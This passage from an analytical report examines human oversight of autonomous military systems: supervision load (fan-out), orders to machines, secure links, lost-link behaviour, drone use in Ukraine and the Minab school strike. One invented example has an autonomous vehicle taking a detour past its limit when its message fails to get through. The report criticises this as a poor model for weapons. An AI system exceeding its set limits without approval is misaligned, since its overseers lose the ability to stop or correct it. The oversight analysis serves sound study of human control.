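But the three definitions are written for people to apply. "Hold" allows a unit to fire in self-defence without an order, and the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 was following self-defence rules. A drone has nobody aboard to defend. For the order to require the human authorisation that Thibeau wants over Tehran, it would have to remove the self-defence exception or state exactly whom the weapon may defend.

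"Tight" has a similar gap, because it depends on what counts as positive identification. If a match with a stored profile is enough, a weapon under "tight" can attack based only on its own classification of the target. The order would need to specify which sensors must agree and how often they have identified targets correctly in similar conditions.

"Free" is the hardest to justify because it treats doubt as permission to fire, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to verify targets. Where a commander has good evidence that only enemies are present, "free" and the duty to verify may lead to the same result. Thibeau's example of the Taiwan Strait is less clear than it looks, because the strait is one of the world's busiest shipping routes in peacetime, and some merchant ships and friendly warships might still be there when a war began. Friendly aircraft can also be at risk over open water,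 where the crew of USS Gettysburg shot down a jet from their own side.

A status also sets no limit on duration, area or number of attacks, and a commander cannot change it for a munition that is out of contact. It could be useful alongside the other limits but would be dangerous as a replacement for them.

### How many machines one person can supervise

Any event that returns a decision to a person takes up that person's time. Researchers use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many robots one person can handle. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, based it on two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working well again. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, give the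 formula for identical robots with separate tasks:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a drone can fly for nine minutes unattended and then needs three minutes of attention, the operator can attend to three others in those nine minutes, so the fan-out is 9/3 + 1 = 4. An operator with four such drones has no free time, because each takes three minutes out of every twelve. If two drones need help at once, one has to wait.

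For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues check that each robot's neglect time is at least as long as the interaction times of all the others combined. Suppose two drones can each go ten minutes unattended and need one minute of attention, while a ground robot can go four minutes and needs three. One person can manage all three. A second ground robot would make the team too large, because each ground robot would then have to wait five minutes (1 + 1 + 3) but can go only four unattended.

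A longer neglect time is not always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that an engineer can increase it just by slowing the robot down. Neglect time also depends on the surroundings, since a robot that can cross an open field alone may keep stopping in a street full of rubble. Interaction time grows with the size of the team, because the operator has more robots' activities to remember.

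Researchers disagree about whether the fan-out formula gives too high or too low a figure. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* used mathematics and simulation to show that the largest workable team was always at least as big as the fan-out. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) tested people and found that the two most common models overestimate how many robots an operator can manage. Operators have to guess how long each robot can cope alone, and the less accurate the guess, the fewer robots they can manage. A force that will rely on real operators should give the second result more weight and treat the formula's figure as an upper limit until it has run its own trials.

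*A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) reports three experiments in which commanding robots in groups let one person handle more of them but made each one harder to see and direct. That loss may be acceptable in a search, but in an attack it may remove the detail the person needs in order to object.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has tried both small and large groups of machines. In its CODE programme, one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or GPS, according to *GURU* (2026). Its OFFSET programme aimed for swarms of up to 250 air and ground robots in cities. One OFFSET team ended with a fleet of 44 ground robots and 139 drones, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023). *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*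 (2023) describes a late exercise in which another team tested whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles.

The best workload figures come from the team with 183 vehicles. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, measured the strain on the team's "swarm commander" during the final exercise, at a US Army urban training site. The commander wore a virtual reality headset and physiological sensors and chose from a set of prepared "plays", each of which sent many vehicles on a task after a few adjustments. Drones with low batteries requested replacements without involving the commander.

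The team had more than 100 vehicles out at once and collected data for about ten days. The commander's estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but the commander completed the missions. In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Julie Adams explains that the overloads typically lasted three to five minutes and came at difficult moments, such as on a day with 29-mile-per-hour winds. Workload also rose while the commander adjusted a play, then fell once the vehicles had their orders. Launching a plan that was already complete hardly changed the workload. Adams helped build the system, so an outside test would add confidence.

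The university's summary, *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, reports up to 250 vehicles deployed at once, but the team's own count of 183 is more believable.

These results are good evidence that one person can send 100 robots around a town and keep them working, but not that the same person could check what each robot had found. If each of 100 armed drones needed one five-minute target review an hour, the reviews would take 500 minutes of work every hour and require nine reviewers.

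Too little work can also be a problem. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024), a study of drone supervision with the delivery company Wing, found that overall workload never came near the overload threshold. In one condition, average workload fell by almost ten points between the first routine task and the third. People may pay less attention when they have little to do, so a supervisor on a quiet shift could still miss a rare mistake.

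The size of a swarm can also change suddenly, for example when the enemy shoots down several drones. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, 2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. When the number of drones changed by two from one clip to the next, accuracy barely changed, although people still felt some of the strain of the larger swarm after it shrank. Accuracy fell when the swarm grew by eight drones and rose when it shrank by eight.

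The participants were members of the public, and software could easily detect a missing drone, so the study is weak evidence of how trained operators would perform in combat. It does support adding drones a few at a time. Hunt and colleagues also suggest that designers could use a large change in swarm size to "shock" an operator out of leftover strain. Their own results showed lower accuracy after large increases, so a commander should try this only when reducing the swarm.

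### Commanding machines instead of controlling them

Since nobody can watch 100 robots closely, some writers want to change the demands on the human in charge. The usual demand is for meaningful human control. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) takes this to mean that an operator oversees a system directly and can intervene. It objects that the enemy can jam the link this control depends on, that constant supervision wastes the machine's speed, and that armies already delegate through mission command.

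Under their alternative, meaningful human command, a commander would give machines the same kind of orders and state how much risk is acceptable. In an earlier paper, S. K. Devitt introduced the term and compared such instructions to the advance directives patients write in case they later cannot speak for themselves.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with an invented mission. A soldier is badly wounded, and enemy air defences rule out a helicopter. The commander asks an autonomous ground vehicle to carry the soldier to a field hospital. It offers three routes, and the commander picks the one with partial tree cover. Its orders are to favour concealment over speed, to report if its risk of detection rises above normal limits, and to notify the commander with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey.

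The vehicle raises more dust than expected, so it slows down. This adds 2–3% to the journey, and the vehicle just reports the change. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only detour that keeps the vehicle hidden adds 7%. It tries to notify the commander, but the message doesn't get through at first, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the message partway through the detour and approves.

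This is sensible for an ambulance, since waiting by the tree could kill the patient, but it is a worrying model for weapons. The vehicle went past a limit when nobody could stop it, and approving this afterwards gave the commander no real choice. The order was also unclear. "Notify me with a recommendation" could mean "tell me and carry on" or "wait for my answer", and a human subordinate might have asked which. Orders to machines should separate limits that a machine may relax to achieve its purpose, such as a delivery time, from limits it may never relax, such as a ban on attacking outside an area.

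The evidence for the idea is also thin. Hepworth and colleagues use the story of a fictional vehicle to revise an earlier assessment of which principles of mission command suit machines. They change "shared understanding" from "yes and no" to "yes", in the limited sense that the machine can hold a working model of the mission. They acknowledge that researchers have no agreed definition of a machine's understanding and no way to measure it. A commander would therefore have to rely on trials of the particular machine on similar missions.

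Soldiers may also believe a machine understands what it is doing when it doesn't. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its programming makes it favour a familiar radio beacon. The soldiers might start to treat it like a loyal dog.

Annett and Giordano, in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, argue that a person who approves only the final strike acts too late, because algorithms may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets. If software reduces 40 possible targets to three, an officer can reject all three and still never learn about the other 37. But requiring approval at every earlier step would lose the speed that made the software attractive.

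Annett and Giordano would build the commander's intent into the software beforehand, as constraints and weights. Slow-changing goals, such as the purpose of the operation, would steadily influence the machine's behaviour, while the weights would strengthen or damp its quick reactions to events. They express this as a weighting function applied to the machine's range of behaviour.

Their diagnosis is sound and fits the experience with targeting software, but their remedy is still an outline. They give no tested method for turning an order such as "avoid the old town" into weights, and some orders should not be weights at all. If a ban on attacking a clinic is one weight among many, a valuable enough target could outweigh it. A mistake in the settings would also affect every attack, not just one as a mistaken approval does.

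A late check is still useful after people have made the early choices, because civilians may arrive after the commander has written the instructions. Annett and Giordano themselves call for mandatory human checkpoints when a situation passes set thresholds, and for deeper human involvement when the risk is high. A force can accept most of their argument by giving people a say in how the software ranks targets, while still requiring human approval before the strike.

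### Three invented missions

The brigade at the river has three jobs for its machines. An unarmed ground robot is to scout the far bank, a gun is to protect the brigade's base from small drones, and six strike drones are to look for rocket launchers in a town that the enemy holds and civilians still live in. The commander uses the same procedure for each:

1. Identify the worst likely mistake and whether anyone could put it right.
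2. Compare the place, weather and traffic with the conditions in which testers tried the machine.
3. Set the four functions separately.
4. Limit the targets, area, duration and number of attacks, and protect civilians nearby.
5. Name the events that return a decision to a person, and what the machine does if nobody answers.
6. Check that the people on duty can keep up.
7. Decide what would make the commander reduce the machine's freedom.

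| | Scouting robot | Anti-drone gun | Strike drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Robot picks its route and viewpoints | Radar and cameras search | Drones search |
| Analysing | Robot labels objects, an analyst checks the images | Gun's software classifies | Drones label objects, a reviewer identifies them |
| Deciding | Analyst decides whether to report a possible target | Operator approves shots at one or two drones; the gun decides if three or more approach together | Reviewer approves every attack |
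| Acting | Robot drives, hides or retreats | Gun aims and fires | Drone flies the attack, and breaks off by itself if civilians appear |
| Main limits | Four hours, a three-kilometre strip, no farmyards | Small drones only, in a sector over empty ground | One attack per approval, which lapses after two minutes or if the drone loses sight of the target |

The scouting robot gets the most freedom to move because the brigade can accept losing it. It could still run someone over, so it must stop and call its operator when a person comes close. It can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs four minutes of attention, so one operator could handle at most six robots (a fan-out of six). The commander assigns only four to each operator, who is then busy two-thirds of the time and can deal with surprises.

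The commander would reduce the robot's freedom if villagers returned to the far bank, or if fog came down and the testers had never tried the robot in fog. The operator would then steer it past houses. The commander would also restrict its labels if staff began copying them straight into target files, because a wrong label that would once have only wasted an analyst's time could then lead to a strike.

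The setting for the gun depends on how many drones its operator has time to check. Its radar detects a small drone at 1,200 metres, and the gun must hit it before it comes within 200 metres. At 40 metres per second, the drone covers that kilometre in 25 seconds. An operator who needs ten seconds to check each drone can approve shots at two in that time. A third would reach the base just as the operator finished checking it. The commander therefore requires human approval for one or two drones and lets the gun fire by itself at larger groups, with the operator ready to stop it. That supervision also keeps the gun exempt from the Pentagon's senior review.

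The worst likely mistakes are shooting down a friendly drone or a medical helicopter, or dropping shells on a village. The commander would go back to requiring approval for every shot if the equipment for identifying friendly drones became unreliable, or when the brigade's own drones were due back in a group. If a helicopter was on its way, the gun would go to "hold", and the order would also remove its authority to fire by itself in self-defence. If people moved into the sector beneath the gun's line of fire, the crew would close that sector. They would switch off the automatic mode if the stop button failed its daily test.

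The strike drones get the least freedom to attack. Suppose 300 civilian lorries and vans drive through the town in a day, along with two launchers. The software flags 90% of launchers and 1% of the other vehicles, so on average it flags 1.8 launchers and three civilian vehicles. Fewer than four flags in ten are correct, and a wrong attack could kill civilians. With only about five flags a day, one reviewer can spend half an hour on each and still have most of an eight-hour shift free. There may be less time if a launcher is about to fire, but the reviewer's workload is light enough to check every flag.

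The drones may cancel an attack without permission but may never start one. If a drone cancels an attack needlessly, the brigade loses a chance to hit a launcher, but it may get another. If the reviewer does not answer, the drone keeps watching and holds fire.

The commander would restrict the drones to watching if the video began to arrive late, if people came out for a market, if reviewers failed to catch planted errors, or if the drones flagged 20 launchers in a morning when the staff expected two. A drone that had lost its link might not receive the order to stop attacking, so each drone must already be programmed not to attack without a current approval.

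## Keeping command over secure links and when they fail

The strike drones over the town may attack only with a current approval from a reviewer. The approval travels by radio, and the enemy wants to read, forge or block it. It also takes time to arrive, so even if it reaches the drone intact, the lorry it covers may have driven away.

### What a secure link provides

A secure link can offer four kinds of protection, and equipment that provides one does not necessarily provide the others.

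| Protection | What it does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Stops an enemy who intercepts a message from reading it | The enemy may still notice the transmission and locate the transmitter |
| Integrity | Lets the receiver detect any change to the message | The sender may have made a mistake in the original |
| Message authentication | Shows that the message came from someone with the right key | The enemy may have captured a radio with the key inside |
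| Proof of who sent it | Lets an outsider establish later whose key signed the message | Someone else may have used that person's terminal |

Encryption scrambles a message with a secret key so that an enemy without the key cannot read it. With some types of encryption, the enemy can still alter the message, so the receiver needs a way to detect changes. The sender's equipment can calculate a short code from the message and a secret key, and send the code with the message. The receiver uses the same key to repeat the calculation and compares the two codes. If anyone has changed one digit of a grid reference, the codes will almost certainly differ. An enemy without the key would have to guess the new code, and a 64-bit code has about 18 billion billion possible values.

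A drone can use a matching code to confirm that its order came from someone who holds the key. But headquarters and the drone share that key, so either could have produced the code, and an investigator cannot use it to prove who wrote the order. A digital signature is better evidence because the sender signs with a private key that nobody else should have, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. If twelve officers share one private key, however, the signature shows only that one of the twelve gave the order.

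An enemy can also record a genuine order and transmit it again later, and it will still look genuine. Each order therefore needs its own number and an expiry time, and the drone must refuse any order whose number it has already acted on.

None of these protections keeps a link open, because jamming drowns out encrypted and unencrypted signals alike with noise. The protections also cannot correct a false report, such as one that calls a drilling rig a launcher.

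A secure link will still carry false information if an enemy deceives the sensor that supplies it. A drone that picks up false satellite navigation signals will sign and encrypt the wrong position, and headquarters will find nothing wrong with the message. Staff can guard against this by comparing the reported position with evidence that the enemy would have to falsify separately, such as landmarks in the video, the drone's own motion sensors or another drone's view.

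### One order and the report that comes back

Suppose the reviewer has identified a lorry driving through the town as a rocket launcher. The brigade commander has kept the final decision on moving targets, and sends the attack order to a drone through a relay aircraft.

| Stage | Check | Effect of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Commander gives the order | The system confirms that this person has logged in and holds engagement authority | The reviewer's picture gets older |
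| Headquarters signs and encrypts the order | The order includes a number, a target, limits and an expiry time | Normally negligible |
| Relay aircraft passes it on | The relay confirms that the order comes from the brigade, without reading it | A busy relay may hold the order in a queue |
| Drone receives the order | The drone checks the signature, number and expiry time | The drone refuses an order that has expired |
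| Drone prepares to attack | The drone still has the same vehicle in view, inside the permitted area, with no civilians close by | The vehicle may have left, or people may have arrived |
| Drone reports back | The report includes the order's number, the time of the latest picture and what the drone did | Headquarters does not know whether the attack is under way |
| Headquarters receives the report | Its equipment checks the signature and matches the report to the order | The commander may send a second drone unnecessarily |
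| Analyst assesses the result | The analyst compares the drone's report with the video | Rescuers may have arrived before anyone considers a second attack |

Before the attack, only the drone's last look tests whether the order still fits the situation.

If headquarters receives no report from a drone, it cannot tell whether the order or the report was lost. Sending the order again under a new number could cause two attacks. Reusing the old number is safer because a drone that has already carried out the order will ignore the copy and repeat its report.

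### A confirmation that is 40 seconds old

In this example, the drone photographs the lorry at 14:00:00, when the lorry is moving at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres an hour). The drone then loses sight of it behind some buildings. The picture takes 4 seconds to reach the reviewer, who needs 25 seconds to confirm the target. The commander takes 6 seconds to give the order, and the order takes 5 seconds to reach the drone. By then the picture is 40 seconds old, and the lorry may be 15 × 40 = 600 metres from where it was photographed.

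If the lorry could have gone in any direction, it may be anywhere in a circle with an area of π × 0.6², or 1.1 square kilometres. With ten moving vehicles per square kilometre, the circle contains about 11. After 80 seconds, the circle is four times as large and contains about 45. A drone that picked the most likely lorry among them would be choosing a target that nobody had confirmed.

The system has to measure a confirmation's age from the moment the sensor took the picture. If it started counting when the reviewer pressed the button, it would leave out the first 29 seconds and show this confirmation as 11 seconds old.

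Staff can estimate a time limit by dividing the distance at which a mix-up becomes likely by the target's speed. With a similar lorry parked 150 metres away, the limit is 150 / 15 = 10 seconds, which is less than the reviewer alone needed. An expiry time therefore can't replace an unbroken view of a moving target. An approval for the brigade's drones lapses after two minutes or as soon as the drone loses sight of the target. With only the two-minute limit, this lorry could travel 1,800 metres before the approval lapsed. Just Security gives the example of a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. At only 5 metres per second, those tanks could have gone six kilometres.

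The time limit still matters when the drone never loses sight of the target, because the surroundings change. While a launcher stays parked, a child walking at 1.5 metres per second can cover 60 metres in 40 seconds.

### What a machine does when it loses its link

A remote platform has lost its link when it can no longer exchange data with its controller. A hill may block the signal for a few seconds, or jamming may block it for the rest of the mission, and at first the platform has no way to distinguish the two. A platform that reacts after two seconds will abandon many missions needlessly, but one that waits two minutes may spend that time following an outdated order. Designers also have to treat a one-way failure as a lost link, because nobody can stop a drone that can't receive orders, even if it still sends video and appears to be working normally on the operator's screen.

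Returning to base saves the machine and whatever it has recorded, which suits the brigade's scouting robot. But the enemy may follow a returning drone to its crew. Friendly air defences could also shoot down a silent aircraft flying towards them, as a Patriot battery did to a Tornado in 2003, so their crews need to know the return route in advance.

Waiting makes sense when a hill or building is probably blocking the signal. But it uses up the battery, and a drone circling in one place is easier to shoot down. The commander has to decide beforehand where the machine goes when its power runs low and how an armed one makes itself safe.

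A third option is for the drone to continue to a target that a person has already confirmed, so that the enemy cannot save a launcher just by jamming the drone's final approach. However, the force can no longer call off the attack, and if a bus stops beside the launcher, only the drone's own sensors can detect it. Losing the ability to call off the attack matters fairly little when the drone is five seconds from impact and much more when it has ten minutes left to fly.

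Finally, the drone could choose new targets itself. This keeps it useful where no link survives, but human confirmation then ends whenever an enemy jams the link or an aerial breaks. A commander who would let the drone choose its own targets in that area even with a working link has little reason to forbid it after the link fails. For any other commander, losing the link weakens the case for allowing it, because nobody can then watch the drone or stop it.

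The brigade's strike drones combine several of these rules. They never choose a new target. A drone with a current approval and its target in view finishes the attack. Otherwise it circles for five minutes, then flies home along a route the air defence crews know.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons explicitly required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications were degraded or lost, they could engage only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. The 2023 version omits this requirement.

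The omission makes only a limited difference. The old rule was one of the conditions for avoiding senior review, so senior officials could apparently approve a weapon that broke it. Under the 2023 text, a weapon that starts choosing its own targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode, so it needs senior review unless an exemption applies. But the old directive stated plainly what the weapon must not do, and a designer now has to work this out from the definitions.

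It is hard to judge how strict the senior review is. Human Rights Watch quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet required it. In 2023 an official declined to tell campaigners whether any had gone through it since.

The 2023 directive's limits on time and area still apply after a link fails. A weapon may carry on while it is within those limits, but it has to stop if it cannot stay within them, because without a link it cannot get the operator input it would need to continue.

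An old confirmation can also affect how the Pentagon classifies a weapon. The Pentagon counts homing munitions that find their target after launch as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximise the chance that the seeker will find only the selected targets when it switches on. A crew that launched one at the lorry's last known position could not be confident of this. If the seeker covered the whole 600-metre circle, it might find 11 moving vehicles.

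Human Rights Watch also criticised the 2023 removal from the directive of a phrase about "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". A Pentagon official explained that the word "control" had raised questions about its meaning. The directive still addresses this risk. It requires protection against tampering and hacking, and it requires officials to keep monitoring whether a weapon can resist interference by unauthorised people.

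### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

In Ukraine, jamming has encouraged the use of drones that can finish an attack after a person has chosen the target. The pilot flies the drone by video and marks the target on the screen. Software then follows that part of the picture and steers the drone into the target, which engineers call terminal guidance. If the link fails 300 metres from the target and the drone flies at 20 metres per second, the software has to steer for the last 15 seconds without the pilot.

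According to The Cipher Brief, full autonomy remains rare in Ukraine. A person approves or supervises most attacks, while software handles the final approach, navigation through jamming and collision avoidance. Links can also fail when the enemy destroys ground equipment. One Ukrainian brigade lost most of its antennas and communications equipment, along with its vehicles and launch sites, to Russia's elite drone unit, Rubicon.

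Ukraine depends heavily on drones. In 2025 it set aside $2.8 billion to buy millions of one-way attack drones, which can cost as little as $400 each. Ukrainian officials credited drones with more than 80% of all enemy targets destroyed by the end of that year. That share includes targets destroyed by drones that a pilot steered all the way, so it does not measure how much terminal guidance adds.

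In an invented example, jamming and other problems defeat seven drones in ten, so a pilot needs 3.3 flights on average for each hit. If terminal guidance reduces the failures to four in ten, the average falls to 1.7. The saving on $400 drones is modest, but the pilot, whom the enemy is hunting, is in danger for about half as many flights per hit.

With terminal guidance, the pilot still chooses the target but has to make the final choice earlier. A pilot who marks a lorry from 300 metres away does so 15 seconds before impact. From three kilometres, the gap is 150 seconds, long enough for people to gather around the lorry or for the software to lose it and follow another. Better software could make this problem worse by letting pilots mark targets from further away. Just Security describes a cautious use of terminal guidance in earlier models of the American Switchblade 600. These could pursue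 a selected target without a link, but operators still largely flew them by hand and gave up control only for the final dive.

Some weapons in the war reportedly go further and attack without a person's approval. Russia deployed the V2U in February 2025, and Ukrainian intelligence called it an autonomous munition. It can reportedly find, select and attack targets with no operator, even where radio control is impossible. Much of this account comes from Ukraine, Russia's enemy, so it needs confirmation from recovered drones or independently investigated attacks. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor can destroy incoming drones without a person approving each shot, but those drones carry no people.

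### Access, logs and the Army's 2025 memo

Encryption protects a message on its way between two computers, but not from someone who already has access to one of them. A headquarters therefore also needs access control, which limits what each user can read, change or approve. A supply clerk may need to see fuel stocks but not target files. An analyst may need to correct a target's description without being able to approve an attack. The headquarters also needs logs of what each user did.

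The US Army found serious weaknesses in both areas in an early version of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), its new system for sharing battlefield data. On 18 July 2025, the Army announced that it had awarded the prototype contract to a team led by the drone and software maker Anduril, with partners including Palantir and Microsoft (U.S. Army, *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award*, 2025). On 5 September, the Army technology official Gabriele Chiulli signed a memo describing "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance", as Pomerleau reported in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

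"We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote in a passage Stone quoted for Reuters. Chiulli added that the Army could not verify that the software was secure, and advised treating the prototype as "very high risk" because an enemy could probably gain lasting access undetected. Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’* reports that any authorised user could reach all the data, the system did not log users' activity, and several applications from other companies had severe vulnerabilities.

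These faults could have made one stolen password very damaging. An intruder with a clerk's account could have read far more than the clerk needed, and without a log nobody could have known what the intruder had read. In a system that also let the intruder edit target files, a gun crew could have received a false grid reference with a valid signature.

The Army and the companies replied that the memo described an early stage of the programme. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said the programme had resolved most of the problems within days or weeks but one application still needed work. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Stone (2025) also reported Anduril's reply that the memo reflected an outdated state of the programme.

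None of these replies shows that Chiulli was wrong. Garciga accepted that there had been problems to fix. Palantir's reply could be true even if other companies' applications had vulnerabilities. Anduril has a point about timing, since the memo came so soon after the contract, but the company also boasted of having a prototype working in a battlefield test just eight weeks after winning the contract, according to BNN Bloomberg (2025). Press accounts describe a risk of intrusion, not an actual intrusion, although one would have been hard to detect in a system without logs.

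The Army has since expanded NGC2. In March 2026, soldiers in an exercise used Anduril's software to feed aerial surveillance into the system. In June, according to Breaking Defense, the Army chose Anduril, with Palantir, to supply the common data layer, the first major NGC2 contract beyond the prototype. The Army tested the system in a larger experiment in California in July, and Army leaders now call it "ready to scale" in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). The Army's assurance that it fixed the early faults is plausible, but the best evidence would come from an independent team trying to break into the version soldiers now use.

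Access also has to end when the enemy captures a drone or a soldier's tablet. Headquarters can cancel the device's keys, but a drone that has lost its link will not receive the cancellation and may keep accepting messages from the captured device. Keys that expire after a few hours limit this danger, but a drone that has been out of contact for too long cannot authenticate itself when the link returns, so its crew may have to recover it before it can rejoin the mission.

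## The Minab school strike, step by step

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school had 403 pupils and stood beside an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base.

The published death tolls differ slightly. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils, and that independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) lists 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead, although many reports called the school a girls' school, along with 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. Iranian state media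 gave a figure of 168, which some outlets report as the total and others as the number of children.

A Tomahawk flies to coordinates that people give it, and people at US Central Command (Centcom), which conducted the attack, approved this target. The Minab strike therefore provides evidence about human confirmation and decision-support software, but little about weapons that choose their own targets.

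Most of what the public knows about the planning comes from anonymous officials. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. Its sources include officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. CNN published separate findings in July, also from unnamed sources. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September without help from the U.S. government, which never answered its three letters.

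### An old record and newer pictures

The US military had classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility for years, and this had once been reasonable. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in a single compound, according to Straight Arrow News. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Bloomberg's analysis found that the new walls and entrances were finished in 2017 or earlier. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

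The check at this stage was to compare the record with a current image. Anyone responsible for the record could have done this with commercially available images in the eight years before the war. Centcom had another chance when it worked out the coordinates. It used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, according to a New York Times report summarised in ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026). An error that lasts this long is mainly an organisational failure, because a working review system would catch what one analyst missed.

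It is less clear what the targeting staff saw. According to The Free Press Journal, The New York Times also reported that they relied on satellite imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. But the painted walls and the pitch were already there in early 2019, seven years before the strike. The image may have been older than reported or too coarse, in which case the staff needed a newer or sharper one. Or the people looking at it may not have recognised a school, in which case they needed better training or more time.

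### The note from 2019

In 2019, one analyst noticed changes to the site and logged remarks about them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Targeting staff used the main database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

The human check worked here, but its result never reached the main record, partly because the two systems did not exchange data and partly because apparently nobody had the job of carrying such remarks across. The analyst, a supervisor or whoever maintained the main record could have prevented the strike by correcting one entry seven years earlier. None of the published accounts explains whether the analyst had the power to correct it or asked someone else to.

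They also leave open how much the note contained. Officials told Bloomberg that it concerned modifications to the site. The details matter because a report of children playing in the yard should have ruled out attacking the building, while a report of a new wall should have prompted a second look.

### Warnings that records were out of date

CNN's sources describe a later and more direct warning. As Straight Arrow News relays their account, Pentagon targeting systems flagged some records on Iranian targets as outdated and in need of review. The records came from two databases, the old Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB) and MARS, the newer, AI-assisted system due to replace it. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders approved some of the strikes anyway. Two of them said the commanders did this for "expediency" while rushing to build target lists, and that the decision contributed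 directly to the strike on the school. US officials neither confirmed nor denied this.

If CNN's account is right, the technical check worked, and the failure at this step was human, because senior officers with the authority to stop the attack overrode the check. They could have ordered a new picture of each flagged site or postponed the strikes on those sites.

Straight Arrow News does not specify that the Minab record itself carried a warning, though the sources' claim about the school implies it. The Free Press Journal reports that investigators found the people who handled the target remained highly confident that it was a Guard facility, which would be surprising if they had a warning on their screens. The commanders may have seen warnings that their staff did not, or people may have stopped reading the warnings because there were so many.

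### Target preparation in minutes

In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg that this demand left less time to finalise targets. The Guard's naval division was high on Centcom's list. Staff entered the Minab site, under its old classification, into the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day.

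In earlier conflicts, staff spent hours preparing a list of proposed targets and assessing how each one served the aims of the operation. With Maven, much of that work took several minutes. That figure covers only the preparation of lists. Nobody has made public how long a lawyer or commander spent on the school.

Maven also may not have shortened the work that would have exposed the error. Software can quickly and correctly rank a naval headquarters as a good target for crippling a navy, but ranking it does not involve checking what the building is. Slower staff might have noticed the playground while comparing targets, or they might have copied the same entry by hand.

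The people who set the deadline could have changed it. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel in the Pentagon's legal office, told Bloomberg that a rush to hit pre-planned targets is different from a rush to answer an attack, especially in a war the country chose to start. The school was a fixed building. If Centcom had struck 900 targets on the first day and spent another day checking the rest, it might have lost some surprise against real military sites, but a doubtful target record was a good reason to accept that loss.

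### Who was meant to catch stale data

Some Centcom personnel expected the Maven software to flag old information or contradictions in the intelligence behind each target, according to officials in the inquiry, who described this as relying too much on the system's AI. It is unclear why the personnel expected this.

A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the quality of the data in Maven or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts also told Bloomberg that the government keeps primary responsibility for data quality. They said users of such tools often come to expect things the contract does not promise.

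So each side could assume that the other was checking. The staff's error was a case of automation bias, but the organisation had not guarded against it. Centcom could have told every user in one sentence what Maven did not check, and tested them by planting a few outdated records in an exercise. Palantir also had a chance to correct the misunderstanding, because some of its employees worked inside Centcom's headquarters in Tampa. But their job was to keep the software running, and no published account shows that they knew what the staff believed.

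Palantir has since changed Maven. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies human reviewers may have missed. It has reportedly caught some anomalies already. The change suggests that such a check was technically possible before the strike, though not that anyone had promised it. Without figures for how many stale records the new feature misses, it also carries a risk, because it gives staff a better reason to hold the belief that proved wrong at Minab.

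### The review that did not take place

Specialists in civilian harm mitigation could have provided another check. They map the civilian surroundings of a target, estimate how many non-combatants are present and propose ways to attack that put them at less risk. The Biden administration built up this work after a drone strike based on a misidentification killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. About 200 people were once assigned to it, according to Straight Arrow News's summary of ProPublica's reporting.

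Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of these units. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he cut staff across several teams by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and cut Centcom's team from ten to one. The Pentagon later refilled a few of the posts to help with the Iran campaign.

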